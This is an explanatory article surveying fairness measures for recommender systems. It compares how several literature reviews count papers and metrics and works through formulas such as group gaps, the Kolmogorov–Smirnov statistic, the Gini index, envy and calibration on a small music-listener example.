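# Fairness measures for recommender systems: what the reviews found and which value questions they leave open

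## What does it mean to measure the fairness of a recommender system?

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for each user, such as songs, job adverts, products, news articles or posts, from a collection too large to look through. Users rely on it to find things that suit them, and the people or firms behind the items (the *providers*, such as artists, employers and sellers) rely on it to reach an audience. A fairness *measure* is a formula that takes a set of recommendations and returns a number meant to indicate how fairly the system serves users or providers. *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers already use over thirty such measures.

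### How a recommender makes a list

*Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2026) describes recommendation as a task with three steps. The system predicts how relevant each item will be to a user, where "relevant" means that the item suits the user. It then sorts the items by that prediction and shows the user the top of the list. It repeats these steps for each user.

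Nobody observes relevance directly, so the system infers it from past behaviour. The signals can be explicit, such as star ratings and likes, or implicit, such as clicks and purchases. Collaborative filtering, a common way to make predictions from these records, assumes that people with similar histories will like similar things. One version gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a predicted score. The system sorts items by this score, and some services then reorder the list, for instance to add variety.

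Suppose a music service has six songs and three listeners. Established artists made songs a, b and c, and newcomers made d, e and f.

| Listener | Ranking, from first place to sixth | Songs the listener likes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a b d c e f | a, b |
| 2 | a c b e d f | a, e |
| 3 | b a f d c e | d, f |

The system did not have the right-hand column when it made the rankings. That column is the answer key.

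### Scoring a system on stored data

The most direct way to test a recommender is on live users, for instance by giving two versions to two random groups. That takes a lot of time and money and requires access to a running service, so most fairness research uses *offline evaluation*. A researcher takes a stored record of who played, bought or rated what, hides part of it, trains the recommender on the rest, and checks the resulting lists against the hidden part. If the researcher hides interactions at random, the recommender may learn from a play in June and then "predict" one in March, so Rampisela points to recent advice to split the whole record at a single date.

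Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, describe offline evaluation as a simulation, which seems right because no real person reads the list. The formula therefore has to include assumptions about how a reader would behave. The simplest assumption is that the reader looks at the first *k* places and stops. The number *k* is called the *cut-off*, and the first *k* places are the "top-*k*". Screens are small, so *k* is usually between 1 and 20.

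Once the cut-off k is set, we can measure *effectiveness*, which is how well a user's list covers the items relevant to that user. *Recall* at k is the share of the user's relevant items that appear in the top k. Listener 2 likes a and e, but only a is in their top three (a, c and b), so recall at 3 is 1/2. If k were 6, recall would be 1 for every listener, because the top 6 would include every song.

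Order inside the top k makes no difference to recall. It does to *NDCG* (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which multiplies each relevant item by a *position discount*, a weight that falls with rank because people look less at lower places. The usual discount is 1/log₂(1 + rank). It gives the six places weights of 1, 0.631, 0.5, 0.431, 0.387 and 0.356. The formula adds up the weights of the relevant items in the top k and divides by the sum that the best possible ordering would have reached:

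$$\text{NDCG@}k = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{k} \text{rel}(r)/\log_2(1+r)}{\text{the same sum for the ideal ordering}}$$

rel(r) is 1 if the user likes the item at rank r and 0 otherwise. For listener 2 at k = 3, song a is the only one of the top three that the listener likes, and it is in first place, so the numerator is 1. The ideal ordering would put a and e in the first two places, for a sum of 1.631, so NDCG is 1/1.631, or about 0.61. If song a were in third place instead, recall would still be 1/2, but NDCG would drop to about 0.31.

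Stored data are incomplete, though. Listener 1 might love song e but never have come across it. Evaluators usually count an item with no recorded interaction as not relevant, so offline scores tend to understate how good the lists are. Ekstrand and colleagues add that missing data become a fairness problem when they affect some people more than others. This is likely to happen to newcomers, since an artist nobody has heard has no recorded interactions.

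### Exposure

Recall and NDCG measure what users get. Providers get attention, and the usual proxy for it is *exposure*, or how much the system shows an item. The crudest version counts how many times the item appears within the cut-off. Song d appears in the top three once, for listener 1, so its exposure at k = 3 is 1.

A simple count gives third place the same weight as first, but users pay more attention to first place. Singh and Joachims (2019), in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, define the position bias of a place as the fraction of users who examine the item there. Operators of a running service can measure it with eye-tracking, or estimate it with swap experiments, which move items between places and compare the clicks. Researchers with only stored data can instead use the discount from NDCG, which the survey *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) includes as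 an option in its general definition of exposure. Song d stands third, fifth and fourth in the three lists. With this discount, its weighted exposure over the whole rankings is 0.5 + 0.387 + 0.431, or about 1.32. With a cut-off of three, it is 0.5.

Another common discount, besides the logarithm, multiplies the weight by a fixed fraction at each step down the list. If that fraction is one half, third place is worth a quarter of first place, whereas the logarithm makes it worth half. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), another survey, reports that researchers have not agreed on how to define exposure, and that their measures differ in how much weight they give to position.

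They also differ on whether every item should get the same exposure or exposure in proportion to its *merit*, which *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) equates with relevance. This choice is independent of how exposure is counted. *Mitigating Exposure Bias in Online Learning to Rank Recommendation* (2024) derives four measures from a single inequality index by either counting appearances or weighting them by position, each with and without merit.

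### Why the loan case does not carry over

Much of the earlier work on algorithmic fairness dealt with yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a bank should grant a loan. Ekstrand and colleagues examine the assumptions behind that work and argue that several of them don't hold for recommendation.

A recommender cannot put two songs first in the same list, whereas a bank can approve two good applicants. In the example, the three lists have three visible places each, and under the logarithmic discount these nine places hold about 6.39 units of exposure in total, however the service fills them. Any exposure song d gains must therefore come from other songs. Some systems also reorder their results for variety, so putting one news article first can make a second article on the same story lose its place further down, even if readers would have found the two equally useful.

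A recommender is supposed to give different answers to different users, and most of its value comes from doing so. Listener 1 likes song a and listener 3 does not, and neither is mistaken. A loan applicant's risk score, by contrast, should not depend on which employee is at the desk. A bank also eventually sees whether a borrower repays or defaults, while a recommender has no comparable outcome.

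A song that does badly in one list gets another chance in the next, which offers a way around the shortage of good places. *Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) proposed that an item's total attention over many rankings should be proportional to its total relevance, even if no single ranking achieves this. Fairness required of many lists taken together is called *amortised fairness*.

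Repetition can also do more harm, because the system learns from how users respond to its earlier recommendations. Suppose the app shows only the top three songs. Listener 3 would like song d, but it ranks fourth, so listener 3 never plays it. The log records no interest, and the next version of the model has no new reason to rank d higher. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) lists this feedback loop among the differences between recommendation and the classification problems that most fairness research addresses. Users can also disappear from the data. Ekstrand and colleagues cite simulations in which a system trained for good average performance neglected the smaller groups, and their members left. The average can even rise when that happens, because it no longer includes the users who were served badly.

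Researchers who study recommender systems have to consider fairness to both users and providers, whereas those who study lending focus on fairness to applicants and hardly consider fairness to banks. The same person can also be on either side of a recommender system. A job seeker is a user when the platform recommends vacancies, and is in effect an item when it recommends candidates to recruiters.

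### Who is compared with whom

*User fairness* usually concerns effectiveness, such as whether the service finds suitable music for listener 3 as well as for listener 1. *Item fairness* usually concerns exposure, and its formulas may or may not include relevance. It matters mostly for the sake of the items' providers.

On either side, researchers can compare groups or individual cases. *Group fairness* means, for example, that newcomers fare as well as established artists. Researchers often take their groups from anti-discrimination law (gender, ethnicity, religion), but they also group users by activity and items by popularity. These groupings can hide unfairness. Rampisela notes that lists can be fair by gender and by age but extremely unfair across combinations of the two.

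*Individual fairness* has two meanings in this literature. The older one requires similar treatment for similar individuals, so someone has to define "similar". Many measures for recommenders drop that condition and calculate how much exposure or effectiveness varies across all individuals. Wang and colleagues use the term for any fairness at the level of individuals, and observe that it can be regarded as a special case of group fairness in which each individual is a group of one. This is mathematically correct, but a score for larger groups doesn't show whether the individuals within them are treated fairly. For example, newcomers as a group could receive exactly half of all exposure while a single newcomer received that entire half.

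### Bias is a fact, unfairness is a claim

No newcomer's song holds first or second place in any of the three lists, as anyone can check. Whether this is unfair is a different kind of question, which counting places will not answer.

Ekstrand and colleagues use *bias* in roughly the statistical sense, to mean a systematic deviation of data, estimates or models from their intended target. They use *fairness* for how a system treats people by some moral, legal or ethical standard. A bias may have no bearing on fairness, and a designer may even introduce one deliberately to correct for another. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction and count position bias among the biases that have little to do with fairness. That is reasonable as a description of reading habits, but those habits also make first place much more valuable than sixth.

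The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because Ekstrand and colleagues also count as bias the gap between the world as it is and the world as it would arguably be without illegitimate discrimination. Nobody can measure that gap before deciding which discrimination is illegitimate. But the distinction works well enough for the output of a recommender. To conclude from "no newcomer ranks first or second" that "the service is unfair to newcomers", we need a *normative claim*, a statement of what ought to be the case. One such claim is that newcomers are owed as much exposure as established artists. Another is that each song is owed exposure in proportion to the number of listeners who like it. A person could accept either claim and reject the other, and whether they judge the same three lists to be fair might depend on which one they accept.

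A fairness measure needs a premise about what is fair before it can produce a score. This premise is often a *target distribution*, the division of exposure or effectiveness that counts as perfectly fair. The formula then calculates how far the actual recommendations are from the target, and this calculation can be correct even if the target is wrong. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in Recommender Systems*, describe such targets as a common way to express a fairness goal mathematically.

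There are so many fairness formulas that researchers need to find out which ones exist before they can sensibly argue over which is best. A *scoping review* searches the literature systematically on a broad question to produce an overview or map of the evidence (Munn, Peters and colleagues, 2018, *Systematic review or scoping review?*). A *systematic review* takes a narrower question, such as whether a treatment works, appraises the quality of the studies and synthesises their results into an answer. Scoping reviews do not pool results statistically and often leave out the quality appraisal (Peters, Marnie and colleagues, 2021, *Scoping reviews*). A scoping review can therefore show how many papers use a measure without showing that the measure is good.

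## What have the reviews counted, and how?

Verma, Gao and Shah (2020) reviewed papers on fair ranking and recommendation from the major conferences and thought that the abundance of fairness measures made it hard to understand how they differ. Several larger reviews have appeared since. Most are presented as surveys, although the broadest, by Deldjoo and colleagues, is much like a scoping review because it maps what researchers study and which methods they use.

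The reviews report different numbers of papers and measures, and they differ on what counts as one measure. Most of these differences come from how each team chose and sorted its papers.

### Seven definitions of fairness

Wang and colleagues surveyed papers from leading conferences and journals. They put the total at "over 60", though their classification table has 74 rows. They describe the survey as systematic, but it has no section on how they searched, so readers cannot repeat the selection or work out which papers it missed.

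They sort the papers by the definition of fairness that each one uses. There are seven:

| Definition | Recommendations are fair when | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | similar individuals, or different groups, get similar outcomes | 45 |
| Calibrated | outcomes are proportional to merit | 24 |
| Envy-free | nobody would be better off with someone else's outcome | 4 |
| Rawlsian maximin | the worst-off individual or group does as well as possible | 3 |
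| Process | the system reaches its results fairly, for instance without using race | 2 |
| Counterfactual | a person would get the same outcome as a member of another group | 1 |
| Maximin-shared | everyone gets at least a guaranteed minimum share | 1 |

Seven papers use two definitions and are each counted twice, and one paper has no definition. "Rawlsian" refers to the philosopher John Rawls, who accepted only inequalities that benefit the worst-off.

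Consistent fairness goes back to Aristotle's rule that we should treat like cases alike, but recommender-system researchers usually require only similar outcomes for everyone.

In the running example, consistent and calibrated fairness agree about the two groups of artists but not about individual songs. The established artists have three likes (two for song a, one for b), and so do the newcomers (one each for d, e and f). Each group should therefore get half of the exposure, whether it is split equally between the groups or in proportion to likes. Song c, which nobody likes, should get a sixth of the exposure if every song gets the same amount, but none if merit is measured by likes.

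Of the 74 papers, 53 work at group level and 24 at individual level, including five that do both. Fairness to items is covered in 47 papers and fairness to users in 30, with seven papers counted under both. Only four papers aim to secure fairness to both sides jointly. Amortised fairness, which is totalled over many lists, is used in 42 papers, and fairness within each list in 29.

In many of the 45 papers, researchers probably chose consistent fairness because equal outcomes are easier to compute than a defensible notion of similarity or merit, so the count may not show that they endorse it. Deldjoo and colleagues similarly suspect that group fairness prevails mostly because splitting people by one attribute is easier than saying what makes two individuals similar.

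The counts are slightly uncertain because they depend on how a reader interprets each paper. The main table lists 24 papers as calibrated, but a second table, which groups papers by definition, lists only 20 of them that way. The other four are listed as both consistent and calibrated in the main table, but only as consistent in the second. This difference doesn't change the order of the definitions.

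### How researchers study fairness

Deldjoo and colleagues were more interested in how researchers study fairness than in classifying definitions of it. They searched DBLP, a computer science bibliography, for titles containing any of ten word combinations, such as "fair recommend", "bias recommend" and "fair ranking". They removed preprints and other surveys. They also followed references from one paper to the next and added papers they knew from specialist outlets.

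That left 268 papers to scan by hand, of which the team kept 157 (the abstract says more than 160). Each paper they kept had to be about recommender systems and mention fairness somewhere. At least two researchers read and classified each one. The team calls this approach semi-systematic, not a systematic review in the strict sense. They left out preprints, which excludes unrefereed work but also, in a field this young, the newest ideas.

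The earliest paper they found dates from 2017. Only 16 works consider changes over time, such as new items arriving or users reacting to what they see. The rest, about nine tenths, score a system at a single moment, so they miss feedback loops like the one that keeps song d in fourth place for listener 3.

Even fewer works (three) deal with causes. Most researchers compare outcomes between groups, for instance by checking whether women are recommended lower-paid jobs than men. In a causal study, researchers try to find out whether a person would have got different recommendations if their gender alone had been different, which a comparison of averages can't settle.

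Deldjoo and colleagues looked at the experiments in 83 technical papers and found that almost all were offline. Six papers involved human participants, and three reported field tests on running services. In one of the field tests, at LinkedIn, a randomly chosen half of the recruiters got a version that re-ranked candidates for gender balance. Only one paper used interviews, so researchers have had very little chance to learn whether the people affected by lists designed to be fairer consider them fairer.

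More than a third of the papers use one of the MovieLens datasets, which are collections of film ratings. Some of these datasets contain no sensitive attributes of users. Anyone can compute a film's popularity from the ratings, however, and researchers often use popularity to define fairness to films. In many of these papers, the researchers seem to have chosen the attribute based on the data they had. The large majority of technical papers also came without shared code or data, so other researchers can't easily check the scores.

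The team mainly criticises the literature for leaving out normative claims, but they also think part of it relabels older work on variety, or on matching a user's past tastes, as work on fairness. If they are right, some of the growth in the number of fairness papers comes from this relabelling.

### Reviews with a narrower or different focus

Vassøy and Langseth (2024), in *Consumer-side fairness in recommender systems*, covered only fairness to users and had the strictest protocol of the group. They searched several publication indexes for work from January 2016 to the start of October 2022 with "recommend" and "fairness" in the title or abstract. Articles had to meet five criteria: deal with recommender systems, address fairness to users, have passed peer review, propose a new method, and test how fair that method was. This left 47 articles, and a flow diagram shows the papers dropped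 at each stage.

They also proposed a new way to sort the work, because they found the scheme of Wang and colleagues too coarse for users. Nearly everything they had collected would have fallen under "process" or "consistent" fairness. "Consistent" can mean that different groups should get the same recommendations or that the recommendations should suit each group equally well, and these two ideas can conflict.

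Vassøy and Langseth call equal recommendations *recommendation parity* and equally good ones *prediction performance fairness*. Suppose that listeners 1 and 2 are over fifty, listener 3 is under thirty, and only listener 3 has song f in the top three. This counts against the service under recommendation parity, because the age groups get different songs, but in its favour under prediction performance fairness, because f is the only song in listener 3's top three that listener 3 likes. If the service replaced f with c, listener 3 would get the same three songs as listener 2, in another order, and would like none of them.

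A further category, *neutral representation*, requires that the list of numbers standing for a user inside the model carry no trace of, say, the user's gender. To test this, researchers train a second model to guess the gender from the numbers. If it does no better than chance, the representation counts as neutral. The test doesn't require looking at the recommendations, which makes it convenient but a bit odd as a measure of how a service treats people. Everything else goes into a "custom" category. One example is a dating service that tries to match each user's stated wish to meet people of their own religion.

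None of the 47 articles tested its method on live users, and 27 of them used MovieLens. Two of the MovieLens versions record users' gender, age and occupation, which explains much of their appeal for research on users. Vassøy and Langseth point out that biased film recommendations do less harm than biased job recommendations, and that hardly any researchers have used the datasets that cover more sensitive decisions.

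In the newest of these reviews, a short 2026 paper titled *A Survey on Multisided Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Shafiloo, Stratigi and Stefanidis sort measures by who is affected: consumers, providers, items or the platform. They report neither a search method nor a count of papers, but they usefully separate items from providers. Wang and colleagues treat fairness to providers as fairness to items at group level, with one group per provider. Shafiloo and colleagues object that a provider can get plenty of exposure while the system recommends only a few popular items from its catalogue. They also cover goods that can run out, such as concert tickets or medical appointments, where recommending the last ticket or appointment to one user takes it away from another.

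They describe early research as mainly concerned with consumers, but the table by Wang and colleagues suggests otherwise. Of its 22 papers from 2017 and 2018, 15 deal with items and 10 with users, including three that deal with both. Deldjoo and colleagues found a rough balance between the two sides in their larger sample. The table is better evidence because anyone can count its rows, but nobody knows how representative that sample is either.

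Computer scientists wrote most of these reviews. An exception is *Investigating Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Howorka, 2024), a systematic review written as a master's thesis in gender studies at the University of Vienna.

Four of the reviews compare as follows. The numbers of measures come from counting the entries in each review's own tables.

| Review | Search | Papers | Whose fairness | Sorted by | Measures |
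|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Leading venues, no stated search method | "Over 60" (74 in the table) | Users and items | Seven definitions | 31 |
| Deldjoo and colleagues | Titles in DBLP, then references and own knowledge | 157 of 268 scanned | Users, items and providers | Group or individual, one or many sides, static or dynamic, associative or causal | 23, described as a selection |
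| Vassøy and Langseth | Titles and abstracts in several indexes, five criteria | 47 | Users | Four interpretations of fairness | 30 |
| Shafiloo and colleagues | No stated search method | No stated count | Consumers, providers, items, platforms | Who is affected | No itemised list |

### Why the numbers of papers differ

Three broader surveys each missed more than half of the articles in Vassøy and Langseth's small sample, although all three set out to cover fairness to users. Vassøy and Langseth made the comparison themselves, counting only articles old enough for each survey to have included. Deldjoo and colleagues had included 14 of 43, Wang and colleagues 16 of 41, and Li and colleagues (2023) 18 of 43.

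This should lower our confidence in any percentage from these reviews. For example, Deldjoo and colleagues report three causal papers out of 157. We can safely conclude that such work was rare, but not that it made up two per cent of the field.

Search terms explain part of the gap. A search of titles misses a paper that mentions fairness only in its abstract, unless someone finds it by following references. Searches can also miss relevant work that uses other terms, such as research on predicting missing links in a network, which may produce a recommender without calling it one. Vassøy and Langseth include articles from 2012 and 2013 by Kamishima and colleagues on making predicted ratings independent of a user's sensitive attributes, whereas the sample of Deldjoo and colleagues starts in 2017.

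The reviewers also differed on what counts as fairness research. Deldjoo and colleagues excluded papers on popularity bias that never mention fairness. Two teams could therefore publish nearly the same method for promoting obscure songs, and the review would count only the paper that used the word "fairness". Vassøy and Langseth generally left out methods that even out quality between active and inactive users, because they considered these part of the older study of users with little data. Deldjoo and colleagues, by contrast, list a user's level of activity among the common attributes in fairness research.

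Group recommendation is another borderline case. The system picks one thing for several people, such as a holiday for four friends, and the goal is to avoid a choice that would make any of them miserable. Researchers worked on this for many years, often without calling it fairness. The reviews by Wang and colleagues and by Deldjoo and colleagues include it, but the one by Vassøy and Langseth doesn't. Vassøy and Langseth also require a study to propose a new method, which excludes any study that only audits existing recommenders.

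### What counts as one measure?

Wang and colleagues list 31 measures, and Vassøy and Langseth list 30. The similar totals are a coincidence. All of Vassøy and Langseth's measures concern fairness to users, while six of Wang and colleagues' cannot apply to users. The lists overlap only in part, so together they contain clearly more than 30 formulas.

The number of measures depends on which ones we count as the same. In 2017 Yao and Huang proposed four ways to compare the errors in a system's predicted ratings between two groups of users. One covers only predictions that are too high, and another only predictions that are too low. Wang and colleagues list these as four measures, while Vassøy and Langseth put them in a single entry with a fifth formula by other researchers. Vassøy and Langseth say they took liberties in grouping similar measures under new names.

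Sometimes the splitting goes in the opposite direction. The simplest group measure is the absolute difference between two groups' averages. Wang and colleagues count this as one measure, whatever quantity is averaged. Vassøy and Langseth count it as two. They place it under recommendation parity if it averages predicted ratings, and under prediction performance fairness if it averages how well the lists suit their users. Both choices are defensible, since one formula is enough to program the measure, but understanding what it implies about fairness requires the distinction.

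The same subtraction also has many names. Deldjoo and colleagues found it called "mean absolute difference", "user-oriented group fairness" and "negative bias" in the literature, and themselves list it as the difference between groups' utility. Wang and colleagues call it "absolute difference", and Vassøy and Langseth call its performance version "group performance difference". Reviewers can hardly avoid adding names, because researchers often introduced measures without naming them. Wang and colleagues mark eight of their 31 measures as originally unnamed.

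The reviews by Vassøy and Langseth and by Wang and colleagues both include a "Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic", which compares how ratings are spread in two groups, but they define it differently. Vassøy and Langseth use the usual definition, the largest gap between the two cumulative curves, while Wang and colleagues describe it as the area between the curves. If the curves lie slightly apart everywhere, the groups would differ little by the largest gap but perhaps a good deal by the area. Readers therefore can't tell which definition a paper used if it reports "the KS statistic" without a formula.

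The reviewers disagree about what some measures are for. The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has nearly everything. Wang and colleagues call it the most common measure of consistent fairness between individuals. But Deldjoo and colleagues list it in their table of group measures, as a sign that a system concentrates on few items.

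A deeper problem with counting formulas is that some measures of consistent and calibrated fairness turn into each other, as Wang and colleagues point out. A measure of calibrated fairness compares each item's actual share of exposure with the share it merits. If we declare that all items merit equal shares, the same formula measures consistent fairness. This is one measure if we count only the calculation, but two if we count each target distribution separately.

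Some measures are defined differently but behave alike in practice. One can only identify them by running the measures on the same recommendations and comparing the results, as Rampisela and colleagues did. They found that some measures led to similar conclusions, so computing one of them may be enough. They also found that group measures cannot stand in for individual ones, so no single measure can replace the whole list.

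Vassøy and Langseth want the field to use fewer measures, and suggest that researchers analyse the properties of overlapping measures and keep the best. This seems right for near-duplicates, but less clearly right for measures that overlap in form and have different targets. Choosing between those is partly a question of what people are owed, so analysing their mathematical properties won't settle it.

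### What a tally of papers cannot show

The number of papers that use a measure can overstate how established it is, because the same people may have written all of them. In Vassøy and Langseth's tables, 17 of the 30 measures appear in only one study. Another four appear in two or three studies each, but those studies come from one team or from teams that share members. For instance, all three uses of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic are by Kamishima and colleagues. Only the remaining nine measures have been used by unconnected researchers.

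Even for those nine, the fact that researchers use them is weak evidence of their quality. Researchers who propose a new method need to compare it with earlier ones, and the simplest way is to reuse an earlier paper's dataset and measure, so a poor measure can spread as easily as a good one. Vassøy and Langseth see benefits in shared datasets, which make results comparable, but warn that success on one dataset may not carry over to the next.

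We also learn little from the tallies about how unfair actual services are. Researchers might write a hundred papers on popularity because the problem is grave, or because a dataset makes popularity easy to study. Deldjoo and colleagues found that most technical papers propose ways to make recommendations fairer. They think there may be too little work on what makes recommendations unfair in a particular domain, and on how severe the problem is there.

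## How is fairness to users measured?

Most measures of fairness to users involve two steps. An evaluator first scores how well each user's list suits that user, for instance with recall or NDCG, and then combines the users' scores into one number. There are many ways to combine the scores, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same lists.

Suppose that the music service in the running example shows only the top two songs, so k = 2.

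| Listener | Top two songs | Songs the listener likes | Recall at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a b | a, b | 2/2 = 1 |
| 2 | a c | a, e | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| 3 | b a | d, f | 0/2 = 0 |

The average recall is 0.5. In the formulas below, S(u) stands for the effectiveness score of user u, which in this example is recall.

### Gaps between groups

As a formula, the absolute difference between two groups' averages is

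$$\text{gap} = \left|\,\overline{S}(G_1) - \overline{S}(G_2)\,\right|$$

Vassøy and Langseth found that eight of 47 studies compare groups in this way, though some only show the scores side by side in a table or graph.

If listeners 1 and 2 are over fifty and listener 3 is under thirty, the group averages are 0.75 and 0, so the gap is 0.75. If listeners 1 and 3 are women and listener 2 is a man, the averages for women and men are both 0.5, so the gap is 0, although one woman gets every song she likes and the other gets none.

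With three or more groups, researchers can subtract the lowest average from the highest or calculate the variance of the averages. If each listener counts as a group of one, the largest gap is 1 − 0 = 1.

Comparing the whole distribution of scores can reveal what the averages hide. The usual form of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is

$$\text{KS} = \max_x \left|F_1(x) - F_2(x)\right|$$

where F(x) is the share of a group with a score of x or less. At x = 0.2, this share is 1/2 for the women (listener 3 scores 0) and 0 for the man. At x = 0.7, it is still 1/2 for the women but 1 for the man. The two curves are never more than half apart, so KS is 0.5, whereas the gap in averages was 0. The version that Wang and colleagues print would miss this. It takes the absolute value only after adding everything up, so the stretch where the women's curve is higher cancels the stretch where it is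 lower, and the result is 0.

Researchers have mostly applied the KS statistic to predicted ratings, not to effectiveness. A low value then means that predicted ratings are distributed similarly in both groups, whether or not the predictions are accurate.

Wang and colleagues also list the F-statistic, which divides the variance between groups by the variance within them. Statisticians use it to judge whether a gap could be due to chance. As a fairness score, it oddly improves if the members of each group get more unequal service while the group averages stay the same.

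### Errors in predicted ratings

Some services predict how many stars a user would give an item. Yao and Huang's four measures compare the errors in these predictions. Let e₁ be the average predicted rating of an item in group 1 minus the average true rating, and e₂ the same for group 2. For each item, the evaluator computes one of these differences, and then averages it over all items:

$$\begin{aligned}
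\text{value unfairness:}\quad & |e_1 - e_2| \\
\text{absolute unfairness:}\quad & \big|\,|e_1| - |e_2|\,\big| \\
\text{overestimation unfairness:}\quad & |\max(0, e_1) - \max(0, e_2)| \\
\text{underestimation unfairness:}\quad & |\max(0, -e_1) - \max(0, -e_2)|
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the service's predicted ratings for song d are half a star too high for women and half a star too low for men. Value unfairness is then |0.5 − (−0.5)| = 1, and overestimation and underestimation unfairness are 0.5 each. Absolute unfairness is 0 because the two errors are equally large. A score of 0 is strange if women get a song they don't much care for and men miss one they would enjoy.

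Errors can also cancel out within a group. If the prediction is one star too high for one woman and one star too low for another, the average error for women is 0 and none of the four measures reflects these errors. Vassøy and Langseth describe a variant by Wu and colleagues that avoids this by taking the absolute value of each user's error before averaging.

All these measures give every item equal weight, including items ranked too low for anyone to see. They also require predicted ratings, which many recommenders don't produce because they only learn to rank items.

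### Inequality across individuals

The variance of the users' scores is the average squared distance from the mean. For the three listeners it is (0.5² + 0² + 0.5²)/3, or about 0.17, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.41. The formula Vassøy and Langseth call "utility variance" instead averages the squared differences between pairs of users, which gives (0.25 + 1 + 0.25)/3 = 0.5. For a fixed number of users, both formulas rank recommenders in the same order, but their values are not comparable.

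The Gini index adds up the differences between users and divides by the total:

$$\text{Gini} = \frac{\sum_{u}\sum_{v} |S(u) - S(v)|}{2n\sum_{u} S(u)}$$

Here n is the number of users. The scores of the three pairs of listeners differ by 0.5, 1 and 0.5, which add up to 2. The double sum counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 4. The scores add up to 1.5, so the denominator is 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 9, and the Gini index is 4/9, or 0.44. Researchers also use this index to measure how unequally exposure is distributed among items.

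The Gini index divides by the total, so it would still be 0.44 if the service got worse and every listener's recall fell by half. The variance would drop to a quarter of its old value, which would make the service look fairer.

Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *Stairway to Fairness*, applied the same formulas to groups and to individuals to see how much the two kinds of fairness differ. They had four small language models recommend films, job titles and music artists, and grouped users by three attributes at once, such as gender, age and occupation. When GLM-4-9B recommended films, the Gini index of NDCG was 0.13 across the 12 groups but 0.71 across individual users. When it recommended music artists, the figures were 0.16 and 0.46.

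Part of this difference arises because averaging over many people evens out the differences between them. But however the team grouped users, inequality within groups was nearly as large as inequality across all users. Most of the differences in quality were therefore between people of the same gender, age and occupation, and a group measure would have missed them.

### The worst-off user

*Least misery* is the lowest score of any user. In the example it is 0, because listener 3 gets nothing they like. The min-max ratio, which divides the lowest score by the highest, is also 0.

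These measures respond differently from the Gini index when the best-served user's recommendations get worse. If listener 1's recall fell from 1 to 0.5, the Gini index would improve from 0.44 to 0.33, while least misery would stay at 0.

A single user's score is noisy, so some researchers average the scores of the worst-off few per cent instead, though even this may not be enough. Rampisela and colleagues note that individual users often score zero, since most recommenders fail to find any hidden item for many people. They therefore computed the worst-off score only for groups, as the average of the worst quarter. On the job data, this score was still 0 for all eight combinations of model and prompt, so it could not distinguish between them.

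### Envy

To see whether any listener would do better with another's list, we score every list by every listener's likes:

| | With list 1 (a b) | With list 2 (a c) | With list 3 (b a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener 1, likes a, b | **1** | 0.5 | 1 |
| Listener 2, likes a, e | 0.5 | **0.5** | 0.5 |
| Listener 3, likes d, f | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Each listener's score for their own list is in bold, and no other score in the row is higher. The result is therefore envy-free, although the largest gap is 1 and the worst-off score is 0. Listener 3 doesn't envy anyone because nobody's top two contains d or f. An envy measure can detect that a user lacks something only if the service gives it to somebody else.

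When there is envy, its size for user u towards user v is

$$\text{envy}(u,v) = \max\big(0,\; S_u(L_v) - S_u(L_u)\big)$$

where S_u(L_v) is the score of v's list by u's tastes. Researchers can average this over all pairs, take each user's largest envy, or count the users whose envy exceeds some threshold.

Group recommendation needs a different definition of envy-freeness, because the members of a group all receive the same items and have nothing to swap. In one version, a member is free of envy about an item if they are among the members who like it most, say the top 20 per cent. Not everyone can be in the top 20 per cent for every item, so the measure only requires each member to be free of envy about a certain number of items.

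Wang and colleagues point out that envy measures often use the system's predictions of what people like. If those predictions are wrong, the system could wrongly predict that everyone prefers their own list. Testing envy against people's actual preferences requires showing them other people's lists, and some researchers have designed live experiments to do this.

### Changing one fact about the user

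Nobody can observe counterfactual fairness directly, because no stored record shows what the service would have recommended to listener 3 as a man.

Researchers usually test counterfactual fairness indirectly. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that a system is counterfactually fair if the numbers that represent a user inside the model are independent of, say, gender. The classifier test for neutral representation, in which a second model tries to guess gender from those numbers, therefore also serves as a test of counterfactual fairness. Vassøy and Langseth found this test in nine studies. Most of them report the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen woman a higher "woman" score than a randomly chosen man. A value of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than guessing, and 1 means it separates women from men perfectly.

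A low AUC is weak evidence that the information is absent, since a better classifier might still find it. The test is also strict, because if taste in music differs between men and women on average, removing every trace of gender also removes some of the model's information about taste.

### Calibration to past tastes

*Calibration* compares the make-up of a user's list with the make-up of their history. If p(c) is the share of category c in the history and q(c) its share in the list, one common measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

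$$D = \sum_c q(c)\,\log_2\frac{q(c)}{p(c)}$$

Suppose half of the songs listener 3 has played were by newcomers. Both songs in their top two are by established artists, so D is 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1. If listener 1 has only played established artists, their D is 0. An evaluator can compare these values between users or groups with any of the measures above. The categories are often film or music genres. Some researchers use popularity instead, and check whether people who like obscure items get obscure items.

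Deldjoo and colleagues count calibration, which means matching recommendations to a user's past tastes, among the older research topics that are now called fairness. They argue that we would probably call a system poor, not unfair, if it matched everyone's tastes equally badly. But they allow that people with niche tastes may also belong to groups that are marginalised in other ways, in which case better calibration could serve a fairness goal. In news, calibration may do harm, since giving people more of what they already read could add to political polarisation.

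### Treating similar users similarly

None of these measures takes account of how similar two users are, as the older meaning of individual fairness requires. In 2012 Dwork and colleagues made that meaning exact by requiring that the difference between two people's outcomes be no larger than the distance between the people:

$$|S(u) - S(v)| \le d(u,v)$$

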